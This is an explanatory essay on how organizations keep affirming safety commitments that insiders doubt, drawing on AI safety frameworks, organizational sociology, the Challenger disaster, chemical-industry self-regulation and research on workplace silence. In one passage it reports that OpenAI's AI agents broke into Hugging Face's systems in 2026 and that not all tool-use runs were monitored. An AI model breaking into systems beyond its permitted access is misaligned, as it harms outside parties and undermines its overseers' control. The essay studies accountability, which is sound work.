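# Performative compliance with safety commitments that insiders doubt

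## What a safety commitment is and what staff can doubt about it

A safety commitment is an organization's public promise to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. An oil refinery may promise to shut down a unit when the pressure passes a limit, and a developer of AI models may promise to withhold a model that could help someone build a weapon. Organizations sometimes keep affirming such a promise after the staff working under it have stopped believing in it. Outsiders then have to work out whether the promise still affects what the organization does.

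David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's culture broken. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a company can stop when its rules require it and still work in a way that one of its safety staff thinks careless. To judge between them, readers need to know what the company promised and which part of the promise the insider doubts.

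### What a safety framework contains

AI companies put their main commitments in a safety framework, the document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts the contents of those twelve frameworks into nine elements.

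| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | How able a model must be, in a dangerous field, before it needs stronger protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will keep others from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will keep users from drawing on a dangerous capability | 12 |
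| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will withhold a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its testers will avoid underestimating a model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who, inside and outside, oversees the framework | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

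All twelve companies describe safeguards, oversight and a way of changing the document, but fewer say when they would stop. Amazon, Naver and xAI give no condition for halting development, Magic and NVIDIA give none for halting deployment, and Cohere gives none for either. The count is a year old, and companies revise these documents often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, took effect in July 2026, but METR's count used version 2.2.

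A threshold and a halting condition together make an if-then promise. For example, a company might promise that if its tests show that a model can give someone with basic training in biology substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, it will not release the model until outside testers have spent two weeks trying to get that help despite its safeguards, and have failed. An outsider could check the test result that triggers the promise, the action the company must then take, and the event that ends the restriction.

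Real promises vary in how closely they follow this pattern. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, promises to pause further development of a model if it cannot reach the level of security that the model's capabilities call for. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal panel of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, so much depends on what that person considers sufficient.

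Safety commitments began as voluntary promises, and some now overlap with legal duties. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May to cover its obligations in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. Someone at OpenAI who doubts "the framework" could therefore mean either document.

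### Three different doubts

Suppose a biologist at the company with the pathogen promise tells a friend that she doesn't believe in it. She may mean that she expects management to release the model whatever the outside testers find. She may trust management to wait for the testers but think that two weeks of failed attempts prove very little. Or she may think the model offers nothing that a good library doesn't, so there is no danger to guard against. Different evidence would confirm each of these doubts, and the company should respond to each differently.

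If an employee doubts that the company will keep its promise, the evidence is in its records of test dates, the release date, who signed the approval, and what exceptions management granted. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a dispute of this kind from the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Staff lists and reporting lines from before and after July would largely settle who was right. An assessor would also need the launch records to tell whether the team's findings ever delayed a launch. If the doubt proves correct, the remedy is enforcement, for example by giving someone outside the product side of the company the power to block a release. Stricter thresholds would help little, because managers could disregard those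 too.

Release records are much less useful when an insider doubts that keeping the promise would make anyone safer. Much of Robinson's complaint seems to be this kind of doubt. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He is predicting failures even if the company does exactly what it says it does. Testing that prediction would require looking at incidents, how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards, and whether systems that score well on tests do less harm in use.

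xAI's framework offers a more concrete case. METR quotes a rule under which xAI accepts a model for deployment if its "dishonesty rate" stays below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The company could keep that rule at every launch, and its staff could still wonder how much protection a pass provides. Enforcing the rule more strictly would not help them. They would want a lower limit or a better test.

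Companies sometimes concede that their own safety rules are too narrow. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It also wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Staff could have thought the existing rules too narrow without suspecting anyone of breaking them.

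The biologist who doubts the danger itself is making a claim about pathogens and models, and her employer's conduct has no bearing on it. The relevant evidence comes from experiments such as uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much access to a model helps novices with a task. A sceptic could accept every measurement and still object to the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Specialists have not settled the matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi goes through Anthropic's own assessment of its policy and lists among the disappointments that the policy had produced no consensus on how much risk various models carry, especially in biology.

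Better experiments may persuade the sceptics if they are wrong, but if they are right, the company should withdraw the promise and say why. An audit of management would not help in either case. The sceptics also complicate any count of doubters, because a poll that asked staff only whether they believed in the safety policy would group people who think the danger is imaginary with colleagues who expect management to cheat.

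### Decoupling, performance and hollowness

Sociologists of organizations use "decoupling" for a gap between what an organization formally adopts and what comes of it, and they distinguish two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, the organization does not follow its policy. Insiders who doubt that the company will keep its promise suspect this form. In means–ends decoupling, the organization follows its policy, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose. Insiders who think that keeping the promise would make nobody safer worry about this form. Neither term fits insiders who think the danger is imaginary, because they object to the purpose itself.

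Performative compliance means acting and speaking as if following a commitment without letting it affect decisions. At the company with the pathogen promise, for example, the outside testers might get their two weeks and write a candid report, which the company publishes. Everything outsiders can see is in order, but management had fixed the launch date a month earlier and would have kept to it whatever the testers found.

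The form of decoupling here depends on how the promise was worded. The company promised to hold the model back until the testers had failed, so managers who meant to launch regardless had already stopped following the policy. If the company had promised only to commission outside tests and publish the results, the same conduct would have fulfilled the promise as worded, and the fault would lie in a policy too weak for its purpose. OpenAI's rule that its leadership makes the final decision raises the same difficulty. A chief executive who overruled the Safety Advisory Group might be acting within the framework, in which case critics could fault the framework but not allege a violation.

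A hollow commitment is one that an organization still affirms in public but that no longer affects its decisions when following it would mean giving something up. Performative compliance is one way to make such a commitment appear to be still in effect. Several other situations look similar from outside the organization.

A hollow commitment differs from an open breach, in which the company visibly does what it promised not to do. A breach is serious, but it can be a single lapse in a commitment that management otherwise follows, and people can see it and object. A hollow commitment may never be breached. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company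 that gave in to that incentive could say truthfully, for years, that it had always done what its framework required after a threshold was crossed, and an assessor who looked only for violations would find none.

A company can also revise a commitment openly. In February, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its policy that dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and it gave its reasons. Williams and Freund expected this to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, but they still judged it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That seems right as far as the label "performative compliance" is concerned, since a company that has publicly withdrawn a promise is no longer affirming it. We can infer less from the withdrawal about the months before it. Leaders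 may have meant to keep the promise until the day they changed it, or they may have given up on it long before, in which case it was hollow for as long as they went on repeating it.

Some doubt is ordinary disagreement. Two biologists at the same company may argue for months over whether the pathogen threshold is too high, and the one who loses may complain openly. If the company hears them both, sets a threshold and holds back the next model that crosses it, the commitment is working, even if one of them remains unhappy. Some dissent should be expected among people whose job is to imagine what could go wrong.

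### The assessor's question

Staff beliefs are evidence about a commitment, but they can mislead in both directions. Employees may distrust a promise that their managers would keep even if it meant large sacrifices, or trust one that nobody has yet had a reason to break. An assessor needs to find out whether the commitment still changes decisions when keeping it requires sacrifice.

The condition about cost matters because a company indifferent to safety would also run an inexpensive test or publish a report that delayed nothing. The more informative cases are those in which a company gives up money, time or a release because a commitment requires it. These are hard to identify, mainly because it is hard to show that the commitment caused the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI reported giving up both time and computing power. It said it had stopped one kind of training, on its latest models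 intended for release, for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, at which the framework calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. In September the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). The second reason was that OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in would have been a good reason to stop for repairs even without a framework, so we can't tell from the delay alone how much the framework contributed.

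## How a commitment stops governing decisions while the organization still affirms it

The managers who set a launch date before the outside testers had reported knew they were pretending. Much of the research on organizations instead describes commitments that stop affecting decisions even though few people, or none, intend to deceive anyone. An assessor needs to know which of these has happened, because staff who know a promise is empty will answer questions differently from staff who sincerely believe in it or have never had to think about it.

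### Rules adopted for the sake of appearances

Organizations often keep rules and departments that have little effect on their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, attributed this to outsiders' expectations. Investors, courts and the public expect a responsible organization to have certain arrangements, and one without them looks negligent. Their examples included safety rules such as No Smoking signs, which a company needs to avoid a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

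Such a rule can get in the way of the work. It may fit some situations badly, cost money, or conflict with a rule that another audience wants. The organization would lose support if it refused the rule or admitted that the rule doesn't suit the work, and a promise to reform would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations tend instead to keep the rule and loosen its connection with the work. Managers delegate the work to professionals and stop looking at it closely. They state goals vaguely and draw attention to activity, as when a hospital reports how many patients it treats and ignores how many it cures. They also keep inspections few and ceremonial, since a real one could expose the gap between the rule and the work. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate because they find it easier to accept credentials at face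 value.

This can happen without a conspiracy, because insiders assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, overlook anomalies and avoid embarrassing one another. Meyer and Rowan called this habit the "logic of confidence and good faith". If Meyer and Rowan are right, most insiders will have no considered view of whether a safety rule works, because nobody asks them and raising the question would sound like an accusation. Some of the people closest to the work will notice the gap and quietly make up for it. The biologist at the company that made the pathogen promise, for example, might be keeping its models fairly safe through informal checks that are not in its framework.

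Meyer and Rowan developed their account from research on schools, where it is hard to measure what the organization produces. They expected work to follow formal rules more closely where customers can inspect the product. Protection against rare catastrophes is also hard to measure, since a company that has never had a disaster can't easily show whether that is due to its precautions or to luck.

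For two decades the evidence for this kind of decoupling came mostly from case studies. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, measured it across 412 large and medium-sized American companies by comparing the share buybacks they announced with those they carried out. In a buyback plan, a company's board authorizes it to purchase a certain number of its own shares. Investors tend to welcome the announcement as a sign that managers will return spare cash to them, but the plan does not specify when the company must buy. The companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In an average year, a company with an open plan bought 9 percent of the shares available under it. That figure exaggerates the shortfall because a plan could run for several years, but on the researchers' measure of companies' earlier plans, the portion left unbought still averaged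 57 percent.

Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by combining four indicators, including how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors and how many directors had joined after the chief executive. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not carried out their buyback plans, which suggests that executives learned from one another that an announcement could be enough.

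These effects were small. Chief executive power one standard deviation above average was associated with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, against the average of 9. A company that buys nothing under a buyback plan also hasn't broken its promise as worded, and Westphal and Zajac did not observe anyone's intentions. Still, buying was lower where the executives who stood to lose control of the cash had the most say over it, which looks more like choice than forgetfulness, at least among top executives.

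Outsiders who suspect a gap can start checking. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency press organizations to align their practices with their policies, and that means–ends decoupling has become the more prevalent problem. Checking could have this effect because an outsider can verify that a company ran a test on the agreed date, but will struggle to verify that the test would have caught a dangerous model. The company then has reason to put its effort into whatever the outsider can verify, and an audit can become one more procedure whose completion is easier to verify than its effectiveness. Bromley and Powell expected organizations in this position to become more complex internally, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

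The staff of such an organization may work hard and follow every instruction. *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Dick, 2015) summarizes the current theory that means–ends decoupling is difficult to sustain unless the people involved believe the policy is useful. If so, an organization is unlikely to keep following a policy for long when nobody there believes in it. Either management will revise the policy, or staff will begin to go through the motions and the practice will decay.

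### Departures that did no visible harm

People can also gradually abandon a safety rule while still taking it seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident documented the main steps by which the rule was abandoned.

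| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second shuttle flight, gas eroded a primary O-ring, although the design allowed for no erosion | Blamed the putty that shielded the ring, and went on flying |
| Late 1982 to early 1983 | The second ring might not seal if the first one failed | Reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, and waived the rule that required one |
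| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, showed in a test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, and accepted the damage |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had blown past the primary rings in two joints | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas burned through a primary ring and eroded its backup | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's last |

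In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan saw a repeating cycle in this record that she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, and recorded their conclusion that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew and returned, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When the next damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted and no longer with the original design, which allowed for none.

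Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's official procedure for waiving requirements, a practice the commission had treated as reckless. She had expected to find misconduct, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of discovering that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". She also concluded that the engineers' analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

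If an assessor had asked shuttle engineers in 1984 whether they trusted the safety process, they would probably have said yes. Under normalization of deviance, staff confidence is weak evidence that the original standard still holds, because the staff's idea of the standard has changed along with the practice.

This account fits the night before the launch less well. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the company's managers reversed the recommendation after NASA challenged it. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure of the joint could cost lives. Some insiders had clearly stopped believing that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan replies that the years of acceptance also shaped how managers heard the objection. The engineers had little evidence about the effect of cold, and gas had also blown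 past a ring on a flight in warm weather. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, describing her work, says the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that it wasn't safe to fly. Even so, one can blame the managers for demanding proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

The same drift could happen with the pathogen promise. Suppose the company launches a model after ten days of outside testing because a tester has fallen ill, and nothing bad happens. At the next launch, ten days is the precedent, and people discuss whether eight would be enough. Every exception has a reason and a signature, and the people who signed still think they are keeping the promise. Misuse of a model may not be discovered for months, if ever, so they would learn even less from an apparently safe launch than NASA's engineers learned from a recovered booster.

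### Plans nobody could carry out

NASA could at least examine the boosters after a flight, but another sociologist, Lee Clarke, studied plans for events that the planners had little or no experience of. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called these plans "fantasy documents". They included plans to evacuate part of Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear power station, to protect civilians in a nuclear war, and to clean up a very large oil spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska.

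An organization usually writes a fantasy document because regulators or the public want the reassurance of a plan before they accept a dangerous activity, and it can't tell them that nobody knows how to cope with the worst case. The planners treat the unfamiliar event as a larger version of a familiar one. Planners for a nuclear accident, for example, can draw on evacuations for storms and floods, and planners for a huge oil spill can scale up from small ones. The finished plan has timetables, equipment lists and assigned duties, so it seems to rest on knowledge the organization doesn't have. Regulators accept it and the activity goes ahead.

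The oil spill plan for Prince William Sound called for cleanup equipment to reach a damaged tanker within about five hours. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Better discipline would have brought the equipment sooner, but the plan would still have been unrealistic, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that large in open water.

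Clarke did not portray planners as liars. Someone who spends months on a detailed plan can easily come to feel prepared, and senior managers who will never have to carry it out have little reason to question it. We expect the doubters to be further down, among the people who would have to lay the booms or drive the buses. They may be sure that their employer would try to keep its promise but fail.

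In its safety framework, a company might promise to protect its model weights from an attacker whom no company yet knows how to keep out. Until such an attacker comes, the company gives up little by making the promise, and nobody can show that it is false.

### Promises that relieve the pressure to act

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that talking about a goal can make an organization less likely to act on it. Organizations depend on groups that want incompatible things, and they can satisfy some with talk and others with action. A group satisfied by talk presses less hard, which makes it easier to act against its wishes. Suppose an AI company's critics want caution and its investors want quick releases. The company could publish a strict safety framework for the critics and keep a fast schedule for the investors. If Brunsson is right,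 the framework would help the company keep that schedule by reducing pressure from the critics.

A company could keep affirming a commitment that no longer governs its decisions even if no one there was insincere. The policy staff might write the framework and mean every word, while the product staff work to their schedule and have never read it. Only someone who compared the two departments would see the contradiction.

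Some evidence suggests that an empty promise can prevent real change. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) followed over 400 corporations for ten years to study plans that claimed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. They found that the stock market could react favourably to a plan even if the company never put it into effect. Adopting a plan symbolically also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

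A longer test, with pollution as the outcome, comes from the chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes covering more than a hundred management practices. Every member had to adopt it. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and for the first decade the program did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

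King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases for 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size and line of business. Companies that joined were already dirtier than others in their sector, and in the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

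A stricter analysis compared each company only with itself over time. The difference kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left the program during the period. So King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the program did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The comparison with non-members was essential because emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen good progress and might have credited Responsible Care with it.

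Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, returned to the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They used a statistical method intended to separate the program's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1 percent, while plants in the sample were reducing pollution by about 4 percent a year.

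This is roughly what Brunsson would lead us to expect, and King and Lenox had described how it could happen. Membership made companies look alike from outside, so a heavy polluter could use it to hide poor performance and feel less pressure to improve. But emissions figures can't show which form of decoupling occurred. Some members may have ignored the codes, while others may have followed them fully and still improved little, because the codes prescribed procedures and let each company set its own targets. King and Lenox noted that a company could meet the pollution code's demand for waste reduction with a program to use less office paper.

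The industry responded that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That met one of the criticisms, but new procedures are not evidence of lower emissions. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, a period in which outside certification became mandatory, and found no discernible effect on average.

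Emissions also don't show whether managers were pretending, and finding that out requires talking to them. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. Managers tended to decouple on purpose, to serve what they saw as their own interests, where outsiders knew much less than the company did. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, decoupling tended to emerge unintentionally, as managers interpreted the situation differently and each did what seemed sensible. Frontier AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do and also face conflicting demands, so an assessor should be prepared to find both kinds of decoupling, perhaps in the same company.

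### When talk can pull practice along

A gap between words and deeds may also be a step toward better conduct. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued this in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a 2013 article about companies' statements on social responsibility. They regard talk as a kind of action with its own consequences. A company that announces an ideal it does not yet meet gives people a standard to hold it to. Managers may come to feel bound by their public statements, staff can cite those statements when they argue for a bigger budget, and critics can quote them back to the company. If critics treated every shortfall as hypocrisy, companies would learn to promise only what they already do, and this pressure would disappear.

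This argument makes staff doubt harder to interpret. An employee who says the company doesn't live up to its commitment may believe in it more strongly than anyone else, and may use it every week to win arguments. Meyer and Rowan also allowed for such people, since they thought displays of commitment lead staff to work behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

But Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen offered a theory and did not measure how often talk has this effect. The best evidence on when it might comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to self-regulation were more likely to improve their legal compliance if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without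 an explicit threat of sanctions. A plausible reason for the second finding is that a company that promises under threat may only want to make the threat go away. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their word, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters.

The timing of adoption may also matter. Westphal and Zajac's first study of executive incentive plans, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), found that early adopters were more likely to want the plans' intended effects, while later adopters may have wanted legitimacy. By then, a company without a plan had presumably begun to look odd.

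Aspirational talk is most plausible where a company with a good record makes a promise before it has to, and somebody can notice whether it follows through. The companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024 did so voluntarily, but hardly any regulator was then watching AI developers as inspectors watch factories, so their promises met one of Short and Toffel's conditions much better than the other. Factory pollution is very different from AI development, so this is a reason to look closely at those companies, not a finding about them.

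The aspirational account and Brunsson's can be tested against each other because they make opposite predictions about what follows a promise. If making a promise leads an organization to change its practice, the gap between the two should narrow, even when narrowing it is expensive. If the promise relieves pressure to change, the gap should stay the same or widen once critics have gone quiet. A researcher could choose a measure in advance, such as the number of days outside testers have with a model before its release, record it before and after the promise, and compare the change with that at companies that promised nothing. The comparison would have to account for companies choosing whether to promise. A company that was about to improve anyway might announce it first, which would make the promise look more effective than it was. Poor performers might also be drawn to promise, as heavy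 polluters were to Responsible Care.

A promise may also improve practice at companies that did not make it, so looking only at those that did could miss part of its effect. King and Lenox found that non-members began to improve faster after Responsible Care started, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. They suggested, as one interpretation, that the program did more for companies outside it, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

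Disputes inside a company may be more informative than statistical comparisons, since there are only a dozen or so AI companies to compare. If staff have cited the framework in arguments over a launch date, an assessor can find out how often they won, and whether they win more often now than they did two years ago. The company should also have to say when it expects to meet its ideal, because without a date it can use the aspiration to excuse any gap indefinitely. A date matters more for safety promises than for most others, because regulators and customers may rely on them as descriptions of present practice and take fewer precautions of their own while the company is still working towards them.

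## Why staff who doubt a commitment stay silent or repeat it

An assessor who asks how often staff have cited the safety framework to oppose a launch date may hear of no cases. Perhaps nobody had reason to object, or perhaps those who did kept quiet. Some doubters even defend the commitment in meetings and criticise colleagues who question it. Research on conformity explains how this can happen, and why it is so hard to tell whether staff are silent because they are content or because they are afraid.

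### Private doubt and public agreement

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not hold because of how others would react to one's real view. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people deciding what to say weigh the effect on the outcome, the reaction of others, and the satisfaction of saying what they think. One person in a large group rarely changes the outcome, so the decision depends mostly on the other two.

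A biologist may expect management to release its model whatever the outside testers find. If she says so in a meeting, the launch will probably go ahead anyway. She will have been honest, but she may lose the goodwill of the people who decide on her promotion. If that worries her enough, she will say that she has full confidence in the testing.

Her colleagues hear her and become a little more certain that everyone else believes in the promise. If enough people do the same, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly think that most others accept it. They assume that other people's agreement is sincere, even though they know their own is not. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) cites research on American college students, most of whom were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought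 other students were.

Preference falsification does not always involve pluralistic ignorance. Ten engineers who complain to one another over lunch know that they all doubt the commitment, but they may still affirm it in front of a vice president. They would learn nothing new from the published results of an anonymous poll, and the results would not protect them from an angry manager. If each engineer instead believed she was the only doubter, the same poll might, within a day, change what people were willing to say.

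### How one employee can decide whether a hundred speak

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two groups with almost identical members can behave in opposite ways. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. His main example was a riot. Kuran later used similar reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

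Suppose a company has 100 employees, and all of them privately doubt its safety commitment. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak up before she will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each. The employee with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the employee with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

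If the employee with threshold 1 instead waits for two others to speak, the first employee still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so she remains the only one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and every employee doubts the commitment as much as before.

Let F(n) be the number of employees whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have spoken, F(n) will have spoken after the next round, and the process stops when F(n) equals n. In the first company, F(n) is n + 1 for every n below 100, so one more person speaks each round until 100 have spoken. In the second, F(1) is 1, so the process stops once one person has spoken.

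We could see a single objector whether 99 colleagues secretly agreed with her or none did, so we can infer very little from silence about how many people doubt a commitment. A visitor would probably still describe the first company as in revolt and the second as loyal apart from one crank.

A small change in the risk of speaking can also have a large effect on how many people speak. Suppose the second company convincingly promises not to punish critics, and everyone who was waiting for others to speak first now waits for one fewer person. The thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98, and all 100 employees end up speaking. Managers might conclude that their staff had just turned against the commitment, although nobody had changed their mind.

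Employees tend to notice the views of their own team and their seniors rather than those of the whole company, so one respected director may embolden more people than 20 new recruits could. This makes an outcry even harder to predict from outside. When an outcry does occur, some of the critics may not have doubts themselves, because people can also falsify their preferences by joining in once criticism becomes popular.

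### Conformists who punish dissent

The doubters in Granovetter's model only wait. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggested that doubters may also put pressure on one another. Someone who only pretends to agree may worry that others can tell, and may criticise a dissenter to look sincere. In their computer model, a very small group of true believers could set off a wave of conformity and enforcement among people who privately disagreed.

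Willer and colleagues tested this in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted what they thought were three different wines. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C had vinegar in it. Each student saw on a computer the grades of four other tasters, all simulated, who rated A highly and B no higher than C. After the student graded the wines, a fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same high grade.

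Twenty-seven of the 51 students whose data were kept rated B below the identical A. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them in public and half in private. In private, the students who had gone along with the majority gave better marks to the dissenter than to the other conformists. In public, they did the reverse. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter in both settings.

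The second experiment replaced wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text, which the researchers attributed to an eminent Harvard philosopher. Among the 76 students, those who graded the text privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A is 4. Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, students who had joined in the praise marked down the lone critic when others could see their marks, but in private they rated the critic about the same as everyone else.

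A third experiment tested whether this kind of enforcement makes a person's praise seem sincere. Forty-five students read about a person who had praised the same meaningless text in a group discussion, and guessed how that person had rated it earlier in a confidential questionnaire. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 when they were told that the person had also given a critic of the text a low mark for competence, and 6.31 when told that the person had marked everyone equally. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan later examined when an audience believes such a performance and when it becomes suspicious.

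The participants were strangers judging wine and prose, and their judgments had no consequences for them. Professional groups could show a stronger effect because people depend on their colleagues' approval, or a weaker one because a false accusation has consequences. In a pilot with 18 people, the students refused to agree when simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it. Willer and colleagues concluded that mild social pressure may work only when people are somewhat unsure of the truth.

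Safety commitments at AI companies usually leave plenty of uncertainty. For example, an employee can't directly check whether two weeks of outside testing are enough. If the experiments carry over to such companies, the most energetic defender of the testing program may believe in it or may be trying to hide her doubts. An assessor who interviews the framework's loudest defenders and takes them as typical could badly overestimate support for it.

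### What employees say about their own silence

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about times they had not told a boss about a concern at work. Eighty-five percent could describe at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The issues included a colleague's incompetence, pay, company policy and ethics.

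The most common reason for staying silent, given by about three in ten, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Nearly as many feared damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer mentioned punishment. An employer that has never retaliated against anyone could therefore still hear little from its staff.

Most of the people who had kept quiet also said that colleagues knew about the problem and were just as uncomfortable raising it. This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance as a general explanation of silence at work, because these employees knew they were not alone and still kept quiet.

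Forty interviews can't show how common silence is, and the 85 percent figure includes anyone who had ever kept a concern to themselves. Someone who kept quiet about one complaint against a supervisor counts the same as someone who hid a danger for years. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave for staying silent, which an assessor can ask about one by one. A company can address fear of punishment by protecting people who report problems. If staff think speaking up is useless, the company has to show them a decision that changed because someone spoke up.

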